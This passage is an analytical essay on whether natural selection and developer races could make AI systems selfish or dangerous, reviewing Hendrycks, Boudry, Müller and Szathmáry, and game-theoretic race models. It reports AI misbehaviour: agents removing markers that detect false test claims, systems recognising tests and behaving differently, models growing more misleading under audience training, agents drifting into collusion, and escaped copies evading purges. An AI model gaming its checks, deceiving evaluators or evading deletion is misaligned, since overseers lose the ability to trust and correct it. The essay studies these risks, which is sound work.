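**Kinship** explains much of the self-sacrifice in nature. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the helper and the relative are, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion does not depend on it. Two copies of the same model are as closely related as possible, while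 humans and AI systems have no kinship in this sense, so if kin selection acted on AI systems, it would make them favour one another. Hendrycks notes that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

**Reciprocity** can lead even unrelated animals to cooperate. An animal may help another that is likely to return the favour, or help in public and gain a reputation that leads others to help it. In a simple model of direct reciprocity, cooperation can last if the chance of another meeting, multiplied by the benefit of receiving help, exceeds what the helper gives up. Reciprocity could work between people and AI systems while each has something the other needs. Hendrycks thinks that much more capable systems would gain little from cooperating with us, and compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens.

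**Group selection** favours groups whose members make sacrifices for one another. Darwin suggested that a tribe with many such members would defeat most other tribes. But if humans contribute nothing, a group of AI systems that includes humans will lose to one that doesn't. Group selection can also worsen relations between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack outsiders without mercy.

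**Punishment** can take away the advantage of selfishness. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that human societies have punished bullies and cheats for thousands of generations. The tendencies to bully and cheat have survived anyway, because people who have them usually restrain themselves when others might catch them. An AI system that could tell when people were watching might do the same, and punishment would then teach it to restrain itself only when it might be caught.

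Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. He replies that they might sincerely adopt a moral theory that is bad for us. For example, an AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy.

These are good reasons not to expect evolution to make AI systems kind as a by-product. They are weaker reasons to expect AI systems to be hostile, because people may not have to rely on any of these mechanisms. Farmers, for example, can get docile sheep without being related to them, by choosing which ones breed.

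### Bostrom's older version

Bostrom had described a more extreme outcome in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He thought that evolution might eliminate everything we value while continuing to produce intelligence and complexity, whereas many people assume that it tends towards better and more interesting forms of life.

In one of his scenarios, human minds run as software and hand over more and more of their functions to standard modules that do the work better. Eventually the economy may be efficient but contain no conscious minds. In the other scenario, beings remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, music and art may have evolved partly as ways to show one's quality to others, and a future society might find easier ways to do that. Beings that put all their effort into spreading would then outcompete those that still valued such things for their own sake.

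The loss can be gradual and peaceful. Suppose one type reinvests everything and grows by 10% per round, while another spends a tenth of its gains on things worth having and grows by 9%. If they start out equally common, the second type falls to 1% of the population after about 500 rounds. That takes five centuries if a round lasts a year, but less than 17 months if it lasts a day. Hendrycks similarly expects that, among AI systems that can edit their own values, those that value anything besides their own spread will fall behind those that value nothing else.

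This arithmetic assumes that growth continues without limit, that nobody changes the rules, and that enjoyment contributes nothing to output. The last assumption is doubtful for humans, who work badly without rest or company, but it could be true of software. Bostrom proposed that beings who valued things besides growth could coordinate to change the rules, for instance by taxing those who valued only growth. He thought that under some conditions only global coordination would work, because any region that stayed out could fill up with the fastest-growing type.

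### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several remedies and says that each has weaknesses. He hopes that combining them, like stacking slices of Swiss cheese, will cover the holes in each.

Some of the remedies concern the AI system itself. Developers could base its objectives on a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories negotiate and vote. If people gave one theory a 40% chance of being right, it would get 40% of the delegates. An AI that followed the parliament's decisions would be less likely to take any single theory to an extreme. Developers could also add an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks immoral actions. They could use other AI systems to inspect a network for signs of deception. Hendrycks warns that a system may pass every test and behave differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did because their software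 could detect an emissions test. A system might even deceive itself, and a check on its honesty would then find nothing wrong.

Other remedies concern the whole population of AI systems. Boehm describes how early humans joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems, with human help, could likewise join forces to restrain any system that tried to seize power. He calls this alliance an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members turned against humans. It is also unclear why the AI systems would keep humans in the alliance once they no longer needed our help. The alliance is therefore vulnerable to competitive pressure itself.

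In the TIME essay, Hendrycks asks governments to regulate AI before something goes wrong and to pay for safety research, which the market offers little incentive to do. This approach relies on governments rather than on AI systems restraining one another, but governments also compete, and Hendrycks acknowledges that rivalry between nations works against safety measures.

### Cowen's demand for a model

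The economist Tyler Cowen replied to the paper in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen could not see how verbal arguments justified this. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, so he proposed building one and suggested two things it should include.

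At least for a while, people will use and recommend the AI systems that please them, and the model should allow for this. Most of us do not look for ruthless employees, and we may not want ruthless software either. AI systems would then evolve to please us.

It should also allow people to control AI systems through contracts, as employers do with staff whose effort they cannot observe. In the standard theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk can pay a fixed fee and keep whatever it earns beyond that, so it has a full incentive to work well. An agent that dislikes risk needs some guaranteed pay, so it will work less than is ideal, but usually still a fair amount. If AI systems did no useful work, people would stop investing in them, and selection would again favour more useful ones.

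Cowen is right that the outcome depends on quantities, such as how strongly customers prefer honest systems and how often they can recognise one. Bread and bicycles meet the same three conditions and have not become a threat to people. Researchers have since built some models of the kind he wanted. He also complained that Hendrycks relied on odd anecdotes, including a story about cobra breeders in colonial Delhi that is probably false. That is a fair criticism of the paper's evidence, but it does not weaken the main argument.

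His point about contracts is less reassuring than his point about pleasing people. A contract works when the agent wants what it offers, has something to lose and cannot escape the court. If an AI agent caused more damage than anyone could pay for, it is unclear what a company could take from it. The company could sue the agent's owner, but then the owner's incentives matter instead of the agent's, and the owner may not know what the agent is doing.

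### Whether the systems people choose are the ones that harm them

Hendrycks lists four traits that could help an AI system spread: being useful, appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power and resources. Only the first is clearly good for the user, and buyers cannot always tell it from the second. The key question is how often people's choices favour the other three.

GPT-4o shows how selecting for what users like can go wrong, and how people can correct it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of the model that flattered users and praised bad ideas. Users had liked the update in trials, and OpenAI later admitted that its changes to the training had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. It withdrew the update within days, after public complaints. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers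 and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. People's attachment to GPT-4o made it harder to switch off, though not impossible, even if it had no desire to survive.

Buyers can also choose harmful AI systems when the harm falls on other people. A company may be very happy with an AI that writes misleading advertisements for it. The TIME essay gives the example of recommendation algorithms, where platforms kept the versions that held people's attention. Hendrycks says this has already done massive harm.

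Such harm still falls far short of extinction. A product that impoverished or killed its customers would lose sales. As long as AI systems spread by winning human customers, selection favors, to some extent, systems that keep those customers alive and able to pay. The argument extends to extinction only if most AI systems spread in some other way, such as by serving companies that are run by AI systems and sell mainly to one another. Hendrycks's story eventually reaches that point, but Lewontin's conditions do not establish that this would happen.

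### Models trained to win an audience

Researchers can test whether training AI models to win customers makes them less honest, which is a much smaller part of the argument. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and another AI model played an audience of 20 characters, who picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought.

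The researchers used 1,024 items for training in each task and another 1,024 for testing. Another AI model checked the test messages for false or misleading statements. The table shows the variant's results. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won (points) | Misleading messages before training | After training |
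|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. The largest increase was a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts, though more than 95% of those posts still passed the check. The paper's summary lists a 4.9% gain in vote share beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first result is Llama's and the second is Qwen's.

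Lying was probably not the main reason the trained models won. In sales, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, these pitches would explain only a twentieth of Llama's gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something the check did not count as misleading, such as livelier writing. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation did not increase on average.

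They also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. This is good evidence that the training also made the model more persuasive to humans. It does not show that people reward dishonesty, and El and Zou note that real customers might recognise a false claim and punish it.

The experiment supports Hendrycks on one point, that pressure to win an audience can make a model somewhat less honest without anyone asking for it. But the competing messages came from the same model, and no population of AI systems spread or died out. The experiment also didn't involve gaining power or resisting control, so it has almost no bearing on extinction.

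### Agents that learn from their own success

Good behaviour that a company trains into an AI system may also wear off in use. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), Han, Xiong and colleagues tested this with agents that read a record of their earlier choices and rewards before each new decision. They call these agents self-evolving, although only the record changes, not the underlying model.

In one test, agents worked on mathematics problems and could use a programming tool, for a deduction of 0.7 units, or reasoning alone, for a deduction of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units for an easy problem and 5 for a hard one. The researchers had trained some versions of a small Qwen model to use the tool when appropriate. They then gave the agents more and more easy problems, which rarely require the tool, and tested them on hard ones. In one trained version, tool use on the hard problems fell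 from 57.3% to 17.2% over five rounds, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

With this scoring, the agent's average net payoff on a hard problem fell from about 2.5 units to 2.0 because it had picked up a bad habit from easy problems. That is a real reliability problem, but the lower payoff suggests it is not the drift towards self-interest that Han and colleagues describe.

Another test comes closer to Hendrycks's subject because behaviour could spread from one agent to another. Eight agents each started with one unit of capital and decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, each colluder lost 20% and the other agents kept what they had. An agent should therefore expect to gain from colluding if it thinks success is more likely than not. After each round, all the agents saw what the others had done.

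When success required four colluders, the untrained agents colluded 76.8% of the time. Two standard training methods reduced this to 57.1% and 35.7%, but the rate rose again over successive rounds. In one run with trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. In their written reasoning, the agents cited the earlier success. Training had a more lasting effect in a separate bargaining game, where trained agents mostly kept to their assigned side for six rounds while untrained ones increasingly abandoned it.

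The word "collusion" makes the behaviour sound worse than it is in this game, where nobody loses when it succeeds and the same rules could describe colleagues who decide to share information. The test shows that imitation can undo a trained rule when breaking the rule is rewarded, which depends on the environment. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. Whoever sets the rules of such a game can therefore strongly influence which behaviour spreads.

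## Whether humans or the environment decides which AI systems multiply

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold for dogs bred by people as well as for animals in the wild, but breeding produces much friendlier animals. How widely Hendrycks's argument applies therefore depends on who controls the reproduction of AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) compare today's AI systems to bred dogs, because people choose which systems to develop, copy and sell. Two biologists and an AI researcher answered in 2026 that people could soon lose that control. Both sides think that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon that could happen and how bad it would be.

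### The case for domestication

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pictures this as a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension measures one feature of an evolving population. One dimension is how accurately members copy themselves, and another is how much their success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Most animal populations are close to the fully Darwinian corner. Most computer viruses are further away because they multiply without mutating, and empires are further away because they grow and shrink without having clear offspring.

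Boudry and Friederich find several differences between AI development and fully Darwinian evolution. Engineers often make large, deliberate changes, whereas most mutations are small and undirected. Companies also borrow one another's ideas, so a new model inherits traits from many sources besides its predecessor. But they give most weight to who does the selecting, since people could discard the versions they disliked even if every change to a model were random.

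Biologists usually count a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often favoured meek and obedient animals, and people have killed dogs that attacked them or kept them from breeding. Aggressive dogs therefore left fewer offspring, although aggression can help a wild animal reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between definitions of selection. They say he uses one that includes dog breeding to show that selection will act on AI, then predicts selfishness because *blind* selection usually produces it.

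Domesticated AI, meaning systems whose reproduction humans control, could still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could likewise make AI systems dangerous on purpose by selecting those that were best at killing.

Fierce competition can also select for safety. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators ground them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that led to expensive legal settlements and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

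These examples refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they are less useful for forecasting the effects of competition on AI. A plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system may do harm slowly or to people who never chose to use it. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand reactors much better than neural networks. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The breeders' experiments did sometimes go wrong, as when a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

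Unlike a potato, an AI could work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is nearly circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to have a reason to pretend. Selfishness produced by evolution would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it does not address a system that acquired an unintended goal in training and then hid it. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because natural selection plays no part in them.

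Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would expect some to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Biologists say that an animal population "goes feral" when it escapes human control. Intelligent systems might then plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, they add, but humans would have lost control either way.

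### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels, draws a similar distinction. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that no one controls.

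Biologists have studied small digital ecosystems for decades. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray wrote in 1990, short programs copy themselves inside a simulated computer, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processing time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, a review article, shorter programs spread first because they copied themselves faster. Next came parasites, which needed other programs to reproduce. Hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites, and programs with immunity appeared later, and Ray had planned none of these developments.

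Avida is a later system of the same kind, and *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes it as the most widely used in this research. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, once tried to keep its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system test each mutant in isolation and delete any that reproduced faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. A breeder who relies on a test can therefore end up selecting for whatever passes it, even among programs far too simple to intend anything. But these programs did their own copying between tests, which today's commercial AI models do not.

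Cicala (2026) found in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that human-set tasks and spontaneous copying can also interact. The tasks influenced how the programs came to copy themselves, and the copying changed how the population learned to solve the tasks. So a real population of AI systems might not fit neatly into either scenario.

The two sides disagree about one current system. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. A language model alters a coding agent, programming tests score the new version, and an archive keeps promising versions as possible parents. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, so this is still selective breeding.

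Boudry is right about who controls reproduction here, but choosing a test does not guarantee the desired result. In one experiment, Sakana's developers tried to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have run tests, but one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false claims. University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes how self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends partly on how well the score measures improvement.

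### Why escaped systems would be hard to stop

Partial control may make matters worse by favouring the AI systems that are hardest to delete. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic are those best able to resist it, and Müller and colleagues expect the same of AI systems that survive attempts to delete them. If 1% of escaped copies are evasive, and each purge deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of evasive ones, the evasive share rises to about 9% after one purge, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the survivors multiply again between purges, each purge will be less effective than the one before.

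They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. An AI system can pass on its notes, tools and settings, whereas a giraffe cannot pass on what it learned during its life. The system can also improve itself by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that just as bacteria can pick up a resistance gene from an unrelated lineage, a language model might work out what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it. Boudry and Friederich treat such borrowing as a reason to consider AI less Darwinian, but the example of bacteria suggests that a population can be both less Darwinian in this respect and harder to control.

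None of this requires superhuman intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. It also claims that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. That is much less certain, since rabies has spread for thousands of years without threatening to replace us, and people would presumably fight an AI that was consuming their electricity.

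Boudry expects such a fight and thinks neither side would win for good. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He would use well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones. But parasites usually spare their hosts because they need them, and even in nature there are exceptions. A fungus that can survive in several host species has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction. An AI population that could maintain its own computers would need humans even less than the fungus needs any one amphibian species.

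The traits that escaped systems started with would matter too. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. How long such traits last depends on how strongly selection acts against them. If wary copies left 1% more successors than friendly ones, they would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations, or two and a half years at one generation a day. A complex new trait would probably take longer to evolve than an existing one takes to spread, so the calculation is a reason to act quickly after an escape but doesn't prove that disaster would follow.

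### What a major transition would mean

The subtitle of the PNAS paper warns of "a new major transition in evolution". John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry introduced the idea of major transitions in the 1990s. Typically, things that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019). For example, free-living microbes became parts of complex cells, and single cells combined into animals and plants. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that these transitions could easily not have happened.

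Szathmáry fears a transition in which evolvable AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement does not fit the typical pattern of a transition, because a species that displaces another does not form a new whole with it. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted the origin of human language as a transition, which gave people a new way to pass on information, and an AI lineage might qualify for a similar reason.

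In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2023) imagines a case that fits the pattern better. Parents would copy the algorithms on their AI devices to their children's devices, so each human and their AI would be inherited together. Selection could then act on the pairs. People would survive, but they might become as dependent on AI as a cell is on the rest of the body. Whether they would also be disempowered depends on who made the decisions within the pair. The term "major transition" describes the size of a change and does not imply that a bad one is more likely.

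### The exchange of July 2026

Müller and colleagues criticised the comparison with dogs in their original paper. Breeders selected animals for traits such as fur or milk, which did not affect whether people could control them. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system evade control. Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is a sound objection to any automatic link between intelligence and rebellion, but the comparison with chess programs is much weaker for an agent that can write software and use stolen passwords.

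They had also argued that nobody breeds AI centrally. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify the model. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals in the same way, often without a plan. Because they wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind. This reply only works if the breeders' preferences differ. Companies may want different products, but they all prefer systems that cost little to supervise.

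Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argued, among other things, that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and that a limited number of tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure. Even if 10,000 randomly chosen tests find no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Over a billion uses, that could mean 300,000 failures. Every copy of a model also shares the same flaw, whereas a dog with a rare bad temper can bite only the people near it.

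They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. But copying alone would not keep an escaped lineage running.

The sharpest disagreement is about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to escape control. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, argues that current models only appear to deceive. A moth benefits from its disguise because fooling predators helps spread the genes behind it. Boudry says a deployed model has nothing comparable to gain, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

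That may be true of a single conversation, but it is doubtful over a model's whole history. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including answers that deceive the scorer, as apparently happened before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Later versions can inherit this behaviour, creating a feedback loop that rewards deception even if no self benefits from it.

The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying action against a serious or irreversible threat. Boudry thinks the principle has a poor record. For example, it helped block nuclear power, and he blames the fossil fuels burned instead for tens of thousands of early deaths. But he accepts that catastrophic risks may need special treatment and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

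Müller and colleagues go much further, saying that the reproduction of AI must remain under absolute, centralised human control. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving robots, similarly proposed that robots reproduce only in one or a few centres, which would test every new robot, limit the number built per day and have a switch to stop production. This is easier to enforce for robots, which someone has to build, than for software. Absolute control over AI, taken literally, would probably require developers to stop publishing model weights, because no centre can prevent people from copying a file they already have.

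### Pleasing users and serving them

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Boudry. Organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, so they evolved a drive to survive and compete. AI systems, by contrast, produce things for others, and people keep the ones they find useful. Heylighen concludes that this selection makes AI submissive, or even sycophantic, rather than domineering.

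He admits that this creates another problem, because chatbots have encouraged some people's unhealthy beliefs. He cites reports of users who became paranoid or psychotic or killed themselves. These users may have been very pleased with their chatbots, so selection for pleasing people does not reliably produce systems that serve their interests. The outcome depends on whether users find out how an answer affected them.

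Suppose a family of AI models has a frank version and a flattering one, each with 100 users. In both groups, 30 users ask about a business plan that will fail. The frank model warns them, and 15 leave in annoyance, so it keeps 85 users. The flattering model praises the plans, but six of the 30 later realise that it misled them and leave, so it keeps 94. If each version grows in proportion to the users it keeps, the flattering one will have about 73% of all users after ten such rounds, despite serving nearly a third of its users badly. If 20 of the 30 had realised they were misled, the flattering version would have kept only 80 users, and the frank one would have spread instead.

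Boudry would describe this as domestication, because every copy exists because a person wanted it, and the harm comes from human wishes and the pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes. People can also respond, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update of GPT-4o. Müller and colleagues would point out that nobody selected for bad business advice. If a model's weights are public, other companies can build on a flattering version even after its maker withdraws it. Such reuse is already normal. For example, Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day.

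Both descriptions fit, and the case is best understood as breeding by people who are easy to fool. That is bad for users, but it is far from causing extinction, because the flattering model loses users once enough people notice what it is doing. It would become more dangerous if AI agents, instead of people, decided which models to use.

### Signs of a move to open selection

Regulators would need to be able to recognise such a change. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a second letter to PNAS, propose checking AI systems for five properties: they can create new copies by themselves, pass on traits, change those traits, face pressures that favour some variants, and act on the outside world. Many ordinary products have some of these already. The following observations would be stronger evidence that people were losing control of selection:

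- New copies start running without anyone's approval, on computers that the systems have obtained for themselves.
- Prompts, memories or tools pass from one copy to the next without a person reviewing them, and the changes accumulate.
- A lineage keeps growing after its users have stopped wanting it or its maker has withdrawn it.
- The lineages that spread fastest are those that avoid detection or gather resources best, regardless of how customers rate them.
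- The population recovers after a purge, and the survivors are harder to remove than their predecessors were.

The first two would show that an ecosystem scenario had become possible. The others would be evidence that selection was already acting outside human control. If a system copied itself once and people then deleted it, it would meet none of the last three.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, shows that a large population of agents is not enough for the environment to decide which ones multiply. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes tens of thousands of agents posting to one another and calls it the first agent ecology to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. But people had set up the agents, and popular posts did not lead to more copies of the agent that wrote them. Some posts discussed switching an agent's underlying model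 from Claude to Kimi. An agent that switched could keep its memories and instructions while running on another company's model, so an inspector who tracked only models could no longer follow it. Rana and Singh would therefore require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of memories, prompts and tools as well as models.

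## Races between developers and the gradual loss of human influence

Competition among people can make AI dangerous even if no AI system multiplies on its own or seeks power. Grey and Segerie list races between developers among the factors that worsen every kind of AI risk. The simplest model is the game described earlier, in which two developers each choose whether to test their products or rush them out. They would get 3 each if both tested, but a developer that rushes alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so both rush and get 1 each. This result assumes that they play only once and that nobody checks on them.

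### Repetition, verification and penalties

Suppose the two developers compete again after each product with probability *d*. Each tests until the other rushes, then rushes every time after that. A developer that keeps testing can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that rushes now gets 4 this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Testing yields at least as much if *d* is 1/3 or more, so even a modest chance of meeting again can sustain caution. But rushing every time is also an equilibrium, so caution isn't guaranteed.

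The threat of retaliation works only if each developer finds out what the other did. If a developer can rush for two rounds before its rival notices, the threat works only when *d* is at least 58%. The threat fails if both developers know that the next product will settle the race, because there will be no later round in which to retaliate. Many people expect the first very powerful AI to be such a product.

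A regulator can deter rushing with a fine. Rushing is worth 1 more than testing whatever the other developer does, so the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be more than 1. With a fine of 5, inspectors need to catch more than a fifth of the rushers. Inspection can also help without a fine if each developer binds itself to test as long as it can see the other testing. Both developers get 3 under this agreement, compared with 1 each if they both rush.

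### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first AI matters. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

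Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

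or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, safety is 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five such rivals raise the chance of disaster to 80%. If the two rivals halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

The next table shows the chance of disaster when *e* = 1, calculated with the model's formulas. A high μ means skill matters much more than skipping precautions.

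| What each team knows about capability | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

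In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to complete safety. AI companies publish test scores for nearly every new AI system, which puts them closest to the bottom row of the table. But the race model covers only information about capability, so it gives companies no reason to hide their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

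The percentages are not forecasts, since the model assumes that the winner takes everything at once, that no customer or regulator punishes a reckless team, and that every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are. The first two assumptions probably make the race look more dangerous than it is. The third makes it look safer, because a team that underestimates the danger will take more risks than the model predicts.

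*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If five powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 41%. A race would also make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, which both need.

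### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind for money. Their main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company and chose every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

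Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could also lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each round also paid both players 1 unit each if they both chose Safe and 2 each if they both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player received 2.4 units and the other received 0.6.

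In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one switches to Unsafe for one round, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units, even in the riskiest group. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 units in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and about 7 in the group with a maximum of 90%. These two groups therefore faced the same sort of trap as the two developers. The 10% group hardly did, because two of its players who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

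From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. A separate test of how much risk people liked to take did not predict their choices.

The finding in the paper's title is weak and comes from an unplanned analysis. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. There is better evidence that people respond to their opponents. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had chosen it.

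Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a reckless AI developer also endangers other people. Still, if people copy each other's recklessness, the first few moves matter a great deal. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. At 60%, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy, and two players who do this never choose Safe.

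### Races and restraint in 2026

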